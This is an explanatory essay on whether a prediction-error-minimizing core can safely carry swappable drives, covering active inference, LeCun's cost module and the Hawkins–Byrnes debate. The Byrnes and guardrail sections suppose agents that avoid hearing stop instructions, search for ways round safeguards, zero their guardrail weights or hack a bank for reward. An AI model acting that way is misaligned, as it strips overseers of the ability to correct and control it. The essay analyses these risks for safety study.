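# Is prediction error minimization a safe core for an agent with pluggable drives?

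## Prediction error, drives and three ways to combine them

Prediction error minimization means adjusting a system until its predictions come close to what it observes. Much of machine learning works this way. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and a robot can learn by predicting its next camera image from the current image and its next movement. The robot's training produces a *world model*, the learned part of an agent that predicts future observations, including those that would follow from the agent's own actions. A world model does not rank outcomes, so an agent also needs *drives*, built-in signals that make some outcomes count as better than others. Engineers usually write a drive as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number.

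Some researchers want to keep the predictive core separate from the drives, so that they could train one core and then add, remove or replace drives as they please. This design appeals on safety grounds because a system that only predicts seems to have no reason to harm anyone, and an engineer can remove a drive that turns out badly. But an agent that can act can also reduce its prediction error by changing the world to match its predictions or by staying away from whatever is hard to predict. The safety of the design therefore depends largely on whether the agent uses prediction error only to learn or also to choose its actions.

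### Error and surprise

If a device predicts that a room will be 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 23, the prediction error is 3 degrees. Whether that is a large miss depends on how precise the prediction was. *Surprise*, or surprisal, takes that precision into account. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. An event with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits of surprise, because $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit, a certain event none, and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 2 bits are about 1.39 nats. Surprise in this sense can be high without anyone feeling anything. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, a review of the mathematics, prefer "surprisal" because the everyday word has caused so much confusion.

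If the device's prediction is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the surprise of a reading $x$ in nats is

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi .$$

The last term is a constant. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the squared-error term for the 3-degree miss is 9/2 = 4.5. With a standard deviation of 3 degrees it is 9/18 = 0.5. A vague prediction softens the miss, but it has a price of its own in the $\ln \sigma$ term, which is 0 for the sharp prediction and 1.1 for the vague one. Had the thermometer read exactly 20, the sharp prediction would have come out ahead by that 1.1. A model therefore can't keep its average surprise low simply by predicting that anything might happen. (For a continuous quantity such as temperature the formula uses a probability density, so the total can fall below zero. Only differences matter.)

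The device can now eliminate its error by changing the prediction to 23 or by cooling the room to 20. Both reduce the squared-error term to zero, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either, although only the second changes the room. A weather forecaster can only change the prediction, while a household thermostat only changes the temperature, since the readings never alter its set point.

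Buckley and colleagues simulate a simple agent that uses both. It sits on a line near a heat source, where the temperature is 20 degrees, and its desired temperature is 4. The designers write that desire into the agent's model as an assumption about physics, a fixed prediction that the temperature will drift towards 4. At first the agent can't move, so it can only adjust its estimate of the temperature. If it gives its sensors far more weight than its model, the estimate settles on the true temperature. If it weights the two equally, the estimate ends up between the sensed temperature and the desired one. When the simulation lets it move, it travels away from the source until its sensors read 4, so it reaches its goal by making the prediction true.

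The device could also reduce prediction error through easier actions, such as putting its thermometer in a sealed box where the temperature never changes. This is a small version of the dark-room problem, the objection that an agent minimizing surprise should find an unchanging place and stay there.

### Two kinds of free energy

Surprise is often impossible to compute. Observations have hidden causes, and to find the probability of an observation a model must add up its probability under every combination of causes. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives a sense of the scale: 80 unknowns with ten possible values each already require a sum of $10^{80}$ terms. The usual way round this is to hold an approximate belief $q(x)$ about the hidden causes $x$ and to minimize a different quantity, the *variational free energy* $F$. One line shows why it bounds the surprise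 of an observation $y$:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\big[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x,y)\big] = -\ln p(y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big] \;\geq\; -\ln p(y).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So free energy equals surprise plus a penalty for holding the wrong belief about causes.

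Suppose a device has to infer whether a heater is on or off. Both are equally likely, and a "hot" reading has probability 0.4 when the heater is on and 0.1 when it is off. The overall probability of "hot" is then 1/4, so the reading carries 2 bits of surprise. Before the device revises its belief, it still puts 50% on each possibility, and its free energy is 2.32 bits. The correct belief after a hot reading is 80% on, which lowers the free energy to 2 bits, the minimum that revising the belief can reach. To get below 2 bits, the device must either learn a different model or get a different reading, which it can bring about if it has actuators.

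An agent that plans has to score observations it has not yet made. *Active inference*, a theory and agent design that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, does this with the *expected free energy* of a plan $u$. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, writes it as a sum of two terms, which simplify to

$$G(u) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(y\mid u)\,\|\,p_*(y)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid u)}\big[H[p(y\mid x)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} .$$

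The *prior preference* $p_*(y)$ is a fixed distribution over outcomes in which the wanted outcomes are the expected ones. $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. The agent looks for plans with a low $G$. The risk term favours plans whose predicted outcomes resemble the preferred ones. The ambiguity term favours plans that lead to places where observations depend reliably on the hidden state, so the agent can infer that state. In the foraging environment of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), for instance, the ambiguity term leads the agent to the food locations, because it can best resolve its uncertainty about the environment there.

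The same score has another form, goal fit plus information gain:

$$-G(u) = \mathbb{E}_{q(y\mid u)}\big[\ln p_*(y)\big] + I(x;y\mid u),$$

where $I$ is the amount that the agent expects the outcome to tell it about the hidden state. Kouw tests what this does in a T-shaped maze. The reward lies in the left or the right arm at random, and a cue in a third place shows which. Over 200 trials, the agent with expected free energy visited the cue first and then reached the reward every time. A standard planner that gives no value to information ended up in the wrong arm in 18% of trials.

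Risk differs slightly from distance to a target because the agent tries to match a whole distribution. Suppose the preference puts 90% on a comfortable room and 10% on a cold one. A plan that ends in comfort 90% of the time and in cold otherwise matches it exactly and has zero risk. A plan that always ends in comfort has a risk of 0.15 bits, so it scores slightly worse if neither plan leaves any ambiguity. Designers avoid this by setting preferences that are close to certain, as in Kouw's agent, which put 99.8% on the reward.

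The two free energies are also less closely related mathematically than their names suggest. Kouw shows that if one writes an ordinary variational free energy over the same future, the ambiguity term cancels, which removes the incentive to seek information. De Vries restores this incentive by giving the agent's model additional priors that favour informative observations. He argues that large agents made of smaller ones would seek information naturally, but in an artificial agent a designer still has to add the incentive. An agent that minimizes free energy therefore may or may not explore.

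### A passive predictor with a separate planner and cost

The cleanest separation of core and drives is in an architecture that Yann LeCun proposed while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists six modules, including a world model, an actor that proposes sequences of actions, and a cost module. The cost module contains an intrinsic cost, which training cannot alter, and a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun places the agent's "basic behavioral drives" in the intrinsic cost. A LessWrong analysis, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, points out that minimizing the sum of such costs is mathematically the same as maximizing reward, and compares the intrinsic cost to pain, hunger or curiosity in people. Some accounts of the brain similarly separate a subsystem that learns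 from one that steers.

Engineers first train the world model on records of observations and actions, and only this step uses prediction error. The agent then runs in a loop. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the result, and the cost module scores it. After trying many sequences, the agent carries out the first action of the best one, observes what happens and plans again. In the room example, the model would learn how fast an open window cools the room, and a separate line of code would set the target at 20 degrees. Changing the target to 24 would not change the model. If the model predicted 20 and the reading was 23, the error would be used only to correct the model, which could then lead to better plans.

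Working systems follow this pattern. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the world model takes the current image, the position of a ball and five successive movements, and learns to predict the next image and position. Its training targets are the observed outcomes and include no measure of distance to a goal. The goal cost is trained separately. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation as the usual recipe for this family of models. Engineers train the predictor once, and the cost is "written by hand after training", typically as the distance between the predicted result and an image of the goal.

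Hu and colleagues then propose a method that makes the separation less clear. They train the predictor to recover a future state from a noisy copy of it, given the present and the planned actions. To score a plan, they give the predictor a noisy copy of the goal and measure how well it recovers the goal. The error is small if the actions make the goal likely, so the planner picks the actions with the smallest error. On a real robot arm, this method completed 85 of 100 trials, against 60 for the hand-written distance. The planner uses prediction error to choose actions, unlike a system whose predictor is passive. But the error is measured on a goal that a person supplied, so the agent gains nothing by making its own future observations easy to predict. That seems to be a better measure of how far this design is from a surprise minimizer than whether its planner has a prediction objective.

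### An active inference agent with preferences as expectations

Active inference started in biology. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes it as an attempt to explain homeostasis, an organism's ability to keep variables such as blood sugar within a preferred range, by minimizing free energy through both perception and action. After each observation, an artificial agent built this way revises its beliefs about hidden causes by minimizing variational free energy. It then uses its model to predict what would happen under each candidate plan, computes the expected free energy, gives plans with lower scores a higher probability, and acts.

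Prediction error, in its generalized form, serves both perception and control. A drive enters the model as the prior preference. For the room, a designer would write a bell curve centred on 20 degrees, whose width sets how much a deviation matters. *EcoNet* (2025), a system for managing household energy, keeps its prior preferences in a separate vector.

How pluggable such a drive is depends on where the designer puts it. In de Vries's formulation, the preference prior is separate from the predictive model of the environment, so one could replace it without changing the predictions. In the temperature agent of Buckley and colleagues, the desire is part of the predictive model, which is deliberately wrong about how temperature behaves, so changing the desire means changing the model.

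The whole objective can also be replaced. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates three parts of active inference that the framework entangles and most agent designs keep apart, namely updating knowledge, the objective, and selecting actions. It shows that the same machinery can run with other *intrinsic motivations* in place of expected free energy. These are drives that refer to the agent's own information or options rather than to an outside task, such as knowledge seeking or empowerment, the drive to have many possible effects on the world. This supports pluggability, but an agent driven by empowerment would behave very differently from one that prefers 20 degrees.

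### An agent rewarded for low surprise

The third design makes low surprise itself the reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, give the agent at each step the reward

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t),$$

the log probability of the new state $s_t$ under a model fitted to the states that the agent has already visited in the current episode. The agent acts, receives this reward, adds the new state to its record and refits the model. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, the rule that picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode. The policy also sees the current parameters of the fitted model, because its actions affect surprise twice over: they determine the next state, and they determine which states will count as familiar later.

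When the fitted model is a bell curve, the reward is the thermostat arithmetic with its sign reversed. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which applies the method to energy consumption over the hours of a day, gives the reward as minus the sum of $\log\sigma$ and the squared error over $2\sigma^2$. The mean, however, comes from the agent's history, so no designer has to choose a temperature. If the room has mostly been at 23 degrees during the episode, the agent will try to keep it there.

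This model also contains much less than a world model. It records which states are common but not what an action would cause, so "surprise" here means unfamiliarity. Such an agent could be very good at keeping things familiar without an explicit theory of how its surroundings work.

Other drives enter by addition. Berseth and colleagues use

$$r_{\text{combined}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}},$$

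with the weight $\alpha$ set so that the two parts have a similar size. In tasks where failure is also a surprising event, such as falling over while learning to walk, the combination learned faster than the task reward alone. The parts need not agree, though. A task reward for 20 degrees and a history of 23 pull the agent in different directions, and removing the task reward leaves the pull towards 23 in place. The same work also sets goals by seeding the record with desired states before the episode starts. After the experimenters seeded it with a picture of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its pieces towards that pattern. That brings the design close to active inference, with one difference: the seeded expectation shifts as new states come in, and a prior preference stays where the designer put it.

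### What "safe core" can mean

People who call a predictive core safe may be answering any of three questions, and the designs do differently on each.

Whether the core is harmless with no drive attached depends on the design. Without a cost, the planner in LeCun's architecture has no basis for ranking plans, and the world model just produces predictions, though these can still influence people who read them. An active inference agent remains curious without a drive. If it prefers all outcomes equally, the goal-fit part of the score is the same for every plan, but the agent still seeks information because the information gain term remains. A surprise minimizer without a task still works to make its surroundings familiar, as Berseth and colleagues designed it to do.

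A core that is harmless when it only predicts may not stay harmless once its error drives actions. Suppose an engineer connects a temperature predictor's error signal to the air conditioning. The signal that used to correct the model now controls the room. The predictions may be the same as before, so testing the predictor on recorded data would not show how it behaves when its error controls the air conditioning. Judging its safety requires knowing which error the actions reduce and whether the agent can reduce it in ways nobody intended.

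A harmless core is not necessarily neutral between the drives attached to it. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) shapes a world model's internal representation so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. This significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. The model is as passive as any other predictor, but its training has built in one kind of goal, reaching a given state, and a drive with a different kind of goal would inherit a representation made for that purpose.

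## The case for a world model without goals and drives added separately

People who favour a separate world model usually argue that knowing how the world works does not give a machine goals, which come from another component that its designers choose. If that is right, engineers can improve the world model without making the machine more dangerous, and can focus most of their safety work on that one fairly small component. Jeff Hawkins reached this view from neuroscience and Yann LeCun from engineering, and a mathematical analysis of active inference supports part of it.

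### Hawkins's map

Hawkins co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar circuits, called cortical columns, and that each column learns models of things. A column that receives input from a fingertip learns a model of a coffee cup by recording which features the finger feels at which locations. The model then predicts what the finger will feel after its next movement. If it predicts a rim and the finger feels nothing, either the model is wrong or the cup has changed.

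Hawkins compares a world model to a map. A trader or a raider can use a map to reach a town, but the map has no goals of its own. He thinks the neocortex has none either, and that hunger, fear, aggression and the urge to reproduce come from older structures such as the brainstem, which he calls the old brain. In his view, engineers who want intelligence need to copy only the neocortex, so a machine would fear being switched off only if somebody built that fear into it.

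The book illustrates how the parts work together with an imagined conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex calmly replies that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the plan to cross the field. This is close to the loop in LeCun's architecture, with the neocortex as the world model and planner and the old brain as the cost module.

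Hawkins expects designers to give machines goals, since robots sent to build a settlement on Mars would be useless without any motivation to work. He also expects them to add safeguards, like the system in his car that brakes for an obstacle even while he is pressing the accelerator. For a goal to run away, the machine would have to accept its first instruction but ignore later ones, and it would have to control enough of the world's resources to stop people from intervening. He considers both improbable, so he thinks a runaway goal is unlikely.

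In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jeff Hawkins called intelligence itself "not risky at all". He fears self-replication, which makes an engineered virus deadly even though the virus has no intelligence. He accepts that intelligent machines will sometimes refuse commands, as his car does, but only because someone programmed them to refuse. He does not expect them to invent purposes of their own.

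Some clinical evidence fits this separation. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotions. They kept most of their intellectual ability but made disastrous decisions, and often could not decide at all. So a person's knowledge can survive when the emotional signals that give it value are weak. But the damage in Damasio's best-known cases was in the front of the neocortex itself, which suggests that knowledge and motivation are less separate in the brain than Hawkins's image implies.

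The software that Hawkins's own team is building also blurs the border. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, describe a system named Monty, made of "learning modules" modelled on cortical columns. Each module learns models of objects and outputs goal states, which the motor system turns into movements. If a module's input fits both a mug and a cup without a handle, the module can use its models to compute where a handle would be and output a goal state that sends the sensor there. Other goal states send the sensor to parts of an object that the model covers poorly. Clay and colleagues also intend the modules to change the world, for instance by pushing a button, and intend high-level goals to be broken down into simpler ones for lower modules.

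The movement towards the handle serves the same purpose as the information term in active inference, since the system acts to become more certain. That makes Monty more than a passive predictor. It hardly refutes Hawkins, because a designer wrote this policy and could remove it, and a task such as building a wall would still have to come from outside. However, a system that can choose its own next measurement needs some limits on how it measures. Those limits matter little for Monty so far, because its main test is recognizing objects, and in 2025 its developers were still working on getting it to manipulate them.

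### Byrnes's reply and Hawkins's answers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of this picture and credits Hawkins with pushing him towards it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in 2026, he divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, produces useless outputs at first and improves over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate circuits and sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes avoids Hawkins's labels "old" and "new" because he considers them bad evolutionary history, as the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of both subsystems.

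Byrnes also agrees that a learning system alone would do nothing dangerous, but he objects that nobody intends to stop there: "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" The robots on Mars would have both a model and a set of drives. Each step of Hawkins's argument seems reasonable to Byrnes, but the argument covers only the model, and the drives would decide whether the robots are safe.

The objection becomes stronger as the model improves. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with a drive to increase a bank balance. While its model of the world is poor, it may do useful work for money. With a better model, it can also discover that hacking the bank would raise the balance faster. The agent has become dangerous even though its drive is unchanged and the model still has no goals. An engineer therefore can't certify a drive as safe once and then keep improving the model. Byrnes expects even benign-sounding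 drives to go wrong, but that is a larger argument about the drives themselves.

Hawkins's two safeguards have a similar problem. Automatic brakes work partly because no other part of the car searches for ways around them, but a planner that loses reward whenever a safeguard triggers has an incentive to search for one. A machine could also come to ignore later instructions without anyone building it to do so. If a robot's only drive is to fetch coffee, and its model predicts that a new instruction would stop it, then a plan that avoids hearing the instruction scores better. Hawkins's second condition, that the machine controls enough resources to resist people, is harder to meet, but this gives more protection against weak machines than against strong ones.

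Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. In chapter 10, Hawkins writes that the neocortex learns a model "which by itself has no goals or values". In chapter 16, he identifies "we" with the neocortex's model of ourselves, and describes us as prisoners of a body run mostly by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". He writes that intelligence lets us picture a better future, but that the old brain might still spoil it. If we are the model and the model has no values, we could not prefer one future to another, let alone plan to thwart the old brain.

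Byrnes's explanation is that people tend to attribute the motives they are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, to the neocortex, and the motives they would rather not have, such as hunger and lust, to the brainstem. He thinks all of these motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. If he is right, leaving out the old brain removes curiosity and kindness along with greed, and engineers who want a machine with admirable motives have to build those too.

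Hawkins could also defend chapter 16 by arguing that a neocortex starts without values and acquires some while the old brain trains it. That would remove the contradiction, but a trained model would then no longer be a neutral map. Moving it from one agent to another might transfer some of the first agent's aims with it.

Hawkins does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. He comes closest in a 2025 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, where he repeats the comparison with a map. He adds that the model has to be embedded in something else, that someone has to assign its tasks and goals separately, and that this part calls for care. He thereby concedes Byrnes's main point, but he maintains that the risk lies entirely in how people apply the technology. He also describes again a conflict between the intelligent part of us and our biological past, so he still holds the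 view in chapter 16.

He has sometimes relied on designers' good sense. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post, quotes him telling the podcaster Sam Harris that people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, "But we don't do that." The post objects that this relies heavily on cultural norms, which can disappear.

His own project gives some reason to share that doubt. In a forum discussion, *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, project director Viviane Clay explains that the team released all of Monty's code because it seemed unrealistic to expect one well-meaning organisation to keep control of a powerful technology. She argues that openness helps people find risks and build defences, and that Monty's reasoning is easy to inspect, which makes safeguards easier to add. These are sensible arguments about misuse, but open code also lets anyone attach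 any drive to the core, including a harmful one. Her arguments also don't address the case that worries Byrnes most, in which a careful designer tries to write a safe drive and fails.

### LeCun's cost module and its guardrails

LeCun says much more than Hawkins about how the drives would work. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives them a separate module and describes how it connects to the others. In a kitchen robot, for example, a perception module would estimate the current state of the kitchen, and a short-term memory would record recent states with a score for how undesirable each one was.

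The world model works with an abstract description of the kitchen, so it can predict that a cup will fall without predicting every splinter. It can also represent several possible outcomes when the future is uncertain. The actor's search for a good sequence of actions is slow, so LeCun also proposes training a fast policy to imitate plans the agent has already worked out. By its hundredth cup of tea, the robot would mostly use this policy instead of planning.

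The cost module adds up two sets of terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are the intrinsic costs. LeCun's suggestions include a cost for damage or a low battery, and rewards for exploring new situations, interacting with people and seeing people nearby happy. He wants these terms fixed so that the agent's behaviour does not drift as it learns. If the agent could retrain them, it might learn to remove its own equivalent of pain.

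The critic produces the $\mathrm{TC}_j$. To learn, it takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts its prediction to match. The robot can then learn that leaving its charger with a nearly empty battery leads to high intrinsic cost, even when that cost falls beyond the planner's horizon. The critic uses prediction error only to learn, but its output helps to choose actions. A mistaken critic therefore affects behavior as a mistaken drive would, even though the intrinsic costs have not changed.

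The configurator prepares the other modules for each task. It also sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, which lets the robot focus on one subgoal at a time. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals. This gap matters for safety because the configurator could set a fixed cost's weight to zero, and the cost would then have no effect. A designer who wants an unchangeable guardrail would have to fix its weight too.

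Guardrails are terms in an agent's objective that penalize harmful plans. LeCun expects them to be more dependable than the safety training of language models, which makes harmful answers less likely, though an unusual prompt may still produce one. In the design he calls objective-driven AI, the agent evaluates the guardrails every time it plans, however a request is worded, and it can only carry out plans that score well on all the terms combined.

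Suppose the kitchen robot has to carry a hot pan past a child. Going straight across takes 10 seconds, with a 30% chance of a collision. Waiting until the child has left takes 30 seconds and carries no risk. If the penalty is 1 per second and 100 for a collision, the direct route has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40 and waiting has a penalty of 30, so the robot waits. To make this choice, it needed only a penalty for collisions and a model that predicts them, not training specific to pans and children.

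In the same example, the guardrail depends on the world model's prediction and the weight on collisions. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of a collision at 5%, the direct route's total penalty is 15 and the robot takes it. If the configurator has halved the weight on collisions, the total is 25 and the robot still takes it. Designers could forbid any plan above a certain risk instead of penalizing collisions, which would solve the problem with the weight but not the bad prediction. When the robot acts from habit, it does not compare plans, so the guardrail protects the child only to the extent that it has shaped the habit.

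Critics also doubt that engineers can write the cost terms. A term that penalises hurting people has to recognise people in the world model's internal description, which the model learned for itself and which may shift with further training. If the term differs from what the designer meant, the planner can choose plans that score well but that the designer would reject. Byrnes holds that nobody currently knows how to code a drive that would definitely keep a highly capable AI under control. Some readers of LeCun's paper nevertheless see an advantage in the design. If an agent chose an action because it predicted a particular low-cost outcome, an inspector can look for that prediction, which should be easier than finding the aims of a single large network. This approach works only if training keeps each module to its role, which LeCun assumes more than he demonstrates.

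LeCun has generally replied that safety will come from repeated engineering, as it did with jet engines, and that designers can add a term when they notice bad behaviour. In August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun called the idea a simplified version of his own proposal. He named submission to humans and empathy as two important guardrails, alongside many simpler ones such as not running people over. The simpler ones seem feasible with good enough perception. Submission and empathy are much harder to define, and adding terms after each failure works only if the failures are survivable and the agent does not plan to prevent the repair.

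The systems built so far support the separation better than they support the guardrails. In June 2025, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a version that accounts for actions, using about 62 hours of robot recordings. Without any training on rewards, it controlled robot arms in two laboratories whose data it had never seen, moving objects to match a picture of the goal. Its cost function was the distance between the predicted result and that picture. This is the design LeCun had described, a predictive core with a goal added afterwards, but without an intrinsic cost for harm. The planning work he published with Destrade and colleagues in 2026 also concerns the distance to a goal.

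LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which aims to build world models for systems that can reason and plan, and that people can control. Neither V-JEPA 2 nor the 2026 experiments were designed to test whether guardrails would hold against a planner good enough to look for their weak points.

### Taking active inference apart

LeCun designed his modules to be separate. Active inference is a harder case because it appears to derive perception, action and motivation from the same principle. Some of the literature describes expected free energy as having the same form as variational free energy, or even as following from it. This suggests that an agent that uses active inference to perceive and act must also have the drive that comes with it.

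Biehl and colleagues show that it need not. They rebuild a standard version of active inference and separate the steps. The agent first uses its observations to infer what would follow from each possible sequence of actions. This gives it a set of probability distributions over future observations, hidden states and the unknown rules of the environment. It can compute them exactly or, as active inference normally does, by a variational approximation. An objective then turns the predictions for each sequence $a$ into a score $Q(a)$. Finally, a selection rule picks the best sequence, or draws one at random with a probability such as

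$$p(a) \propto e^{\gamma Q(a)},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the agent favour high scores more strongly.

Expected free energy is used only to calculate $Q$. The formulas for other intrinsic motivations need the same predictions and share many similar or identical expressions, so they can take its place. Biehl and colleagues also keep the feature that gives active inference its name, which is that the same minimization updates beliefs and selects actions. Simply changing the agent's model and approximating the result does not quite reproduce this feature, so they work out the extra step needed. With a particular model of the environment and a small change to the selection rule, their framework also covers universal reinforcement learning, a theory of agents that maximize reward in unknown environments.

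They discuss three replacements for expected free energy:

- Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into its later observations. In a hall with four doors to rooms it can tell apart, a robot has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment over its next observation, and in a locked cupboard where nothing it does makes a difference it has none.
- Predictive information is the amount that earlier observations reveal about later ones. A lamp that never changes gives 0 bits and so does one that flickers completely at random, while a lamp that alternates between on and off from a random start gives 1 bit.
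- Knowledge seeking favours actions that the agent expects to teach it most about how its environment works. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss is worth 1 bit and every later toss is worth nothing.

With the same beliefs about the hall and the coin, a robot would go to the hall if its objective were empowerment and to the coin if it were knowledge seeking. The analysis shows that the objective is a replaceable part of the formalism. Someone can therefore use active inference for perception and planning without adopting its drive to minimize expected free energy, and an argument that this drive is dangerous, or safe, does not automatically apply to every agent that perceives and plans the same way.

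The proof concerns equations in which the beliefs are already given. Over time, an agent's objective also determines where it goes and what it observes, so two robots that start with the same beliefs but different objectives can end up with different models. Experiments would also need to test whether a trained network keeps beliefs and aims separate, because the equations do not guarantee it.

Being able to replace a drive also doesn't make any of the replacements safe. Biehl and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour that different motivations produce, but they do not rank the motivations by risk. None of the three definitions mentions people. A knowledge seeker that is taking a machine apart has no reason to stop because somebody depends on it. An agent that maximizes empowerment gains from keeping its options open, and a person who can restrict those options is, by that measure, a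 disadvantage.

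## The case that an agent built to minimize surprise would be safe

Knowledge seeking and empowerment don't include concern for people, so a designer who wants an agent to treat people well has to add that concern separately. Some researchers think an agent could acquire it by learning to predict people. If the agent then acts to make its predictions come true, it may behave much as people do. On this view, the pressure to reduce surprise makes the agent safer, so engineers should let that pressure guide the agent's actions.

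### Ratoff's argument

In *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, the philosopher William Ratoff (2021) worries that "bad actors" will build AI without good values, whatever careful developers do. He looks for protection that doesn't need everyone's cooperation, and thinks predictive processing may provide it. Predictive processing, which is closely related to active inference, is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces the errors through both perception and action. When a person reaches for a cup, for example, the brain predicts the feeling of an outstretched arm, and the muscles move until that feeling arrives.

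Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, has summarized and criticized the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Future AI with general intelligence will have a predictive processing architecture. Developers may choose it, it may be the easiest route to general intelligence, or it may be the only one.
2. Such an AI learns and acts by minimizing prediction error.
3. It learns from human conduct, which is mostly decent. Hardly anyone tries to take over the world.
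4. An agent that learns from this conduct and acts to fulfil its predictions will behave in the same way.
5. The AI will therefore come to value humanity and avoid doing harm, "regardless of their initial motivation set", and will pose little threat.

The fourth step assumes that the agent counts itself among those whose behaviour it predicts. Suppose it has watched ten thousand customers in a bakery and predicts that anyone who takes a loaf will pay. If it counts itself as a customer, it expects to pay, and leaving with the bread without paying would cause a large prediction error. But it can predict what customers will do without counting itself as one, just as people can predict that a cat will chase a mouse without feeling an urge to chase it themselves. A robot that has noticed how much robots differ from people might expect itself to behave quite differently.

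The claim about initial motives depends on how firmly the agent holds its first expectations. Suppose it starts by expecting to help strangers 10% of the time, then watches 90 encounters in which people help 81 times. If it gives its starting expectation the weight of 10 observations, its new expectation is (1 + 81)/100 = 82%. If it gives it the weight of 810, the result is (81 + 81)/900 = 18%. If a designer has fixed the expectation, it stays at 10% however many people the agent watches. The temperature agent of Buckley and colleagues had a fixed expectation, which is why it kept heading for 4 degrees. A bad actor could fix a harmful goal in the same way, so the argument seems weakest in the case that Ratoff most wanted to cover. An agent whose expectations all change with evidence could instead lose its decency among people who behave badly.

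Ratoff may still be right that an agent can learn motives by watching others. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues that people's values are mainly concepts they learn through language. These concepts guide behaviour partly because people copy what others do and approve of. But Millidge also gives a role to low-level reward signals and reinforcement learning, so in his account values do not come from prediction alone.

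### Millidge's reply

Millidge accepts that an agent that only imitates people would probably be safe. Such an agent maximizes the likelihood it assigns to a record of human actions. It might work out how to seize power, but it would give that plan a tiny probability because people almost never carry out such plans. A plan with a probability of one in a million would carry about 20 bits of surprise, compared with 1 bit for something people do half the time. Greater intelligence would only make the agent better at modelling what people do. This reasoning applies to any imitator, whether or not it uses predictive processing.

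He objects that nobody would build a superintelligence to get this result: "We have plenty of average humans already." Developers want a superintelligence for things people can't do, such as finding a cure that no laboratory has found. Such a discovery is also improbable given a record of human actions, so the property that protects against a takeover also rules out much of what would make the machine worth building.

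"Useless" is probably too strong, since an imitator of ordinary competence that ran quickly and in many copies could do a lot of work. Language models are a partial example. In the podcast episode AXRP *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit describes their initial training as a strange edge case of active inference. They learn to predict, but they lack the fast loop in which an agent's action immediately changes what it perceives, as when people move a hand and see it move. Developers usually then train these models towards particular goals, for instance with human ratings, which fits Millidge's expectation that people won't settle for imitation.

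Jeff Beck, who defends active inference, suggested a compromise in the comments on Byrnes's critical 2023 post, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Developers would first record how often people take various actions and what outcomes follow, and train an agent to reproduce both. They would then train a second agent to achieve somewhat better outcomes with the same mix of actions, to keep it from taking drastic measures.

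Suppose the staff of a clinic treat 90% of patients immediately and ask 10% to wait, and 70% of all patients recover. Developers could ask an agent for 75% recovery with the same 90/10 split. The agent could then improve recovery only by choosing better which patients wait. If that choice makes no difference to recovery, no agent can reach the target. Beck accepts that some combinations are impossible and proposes moving in small steps. The 90/10 split would also allow the agent to make the same group wait every time.

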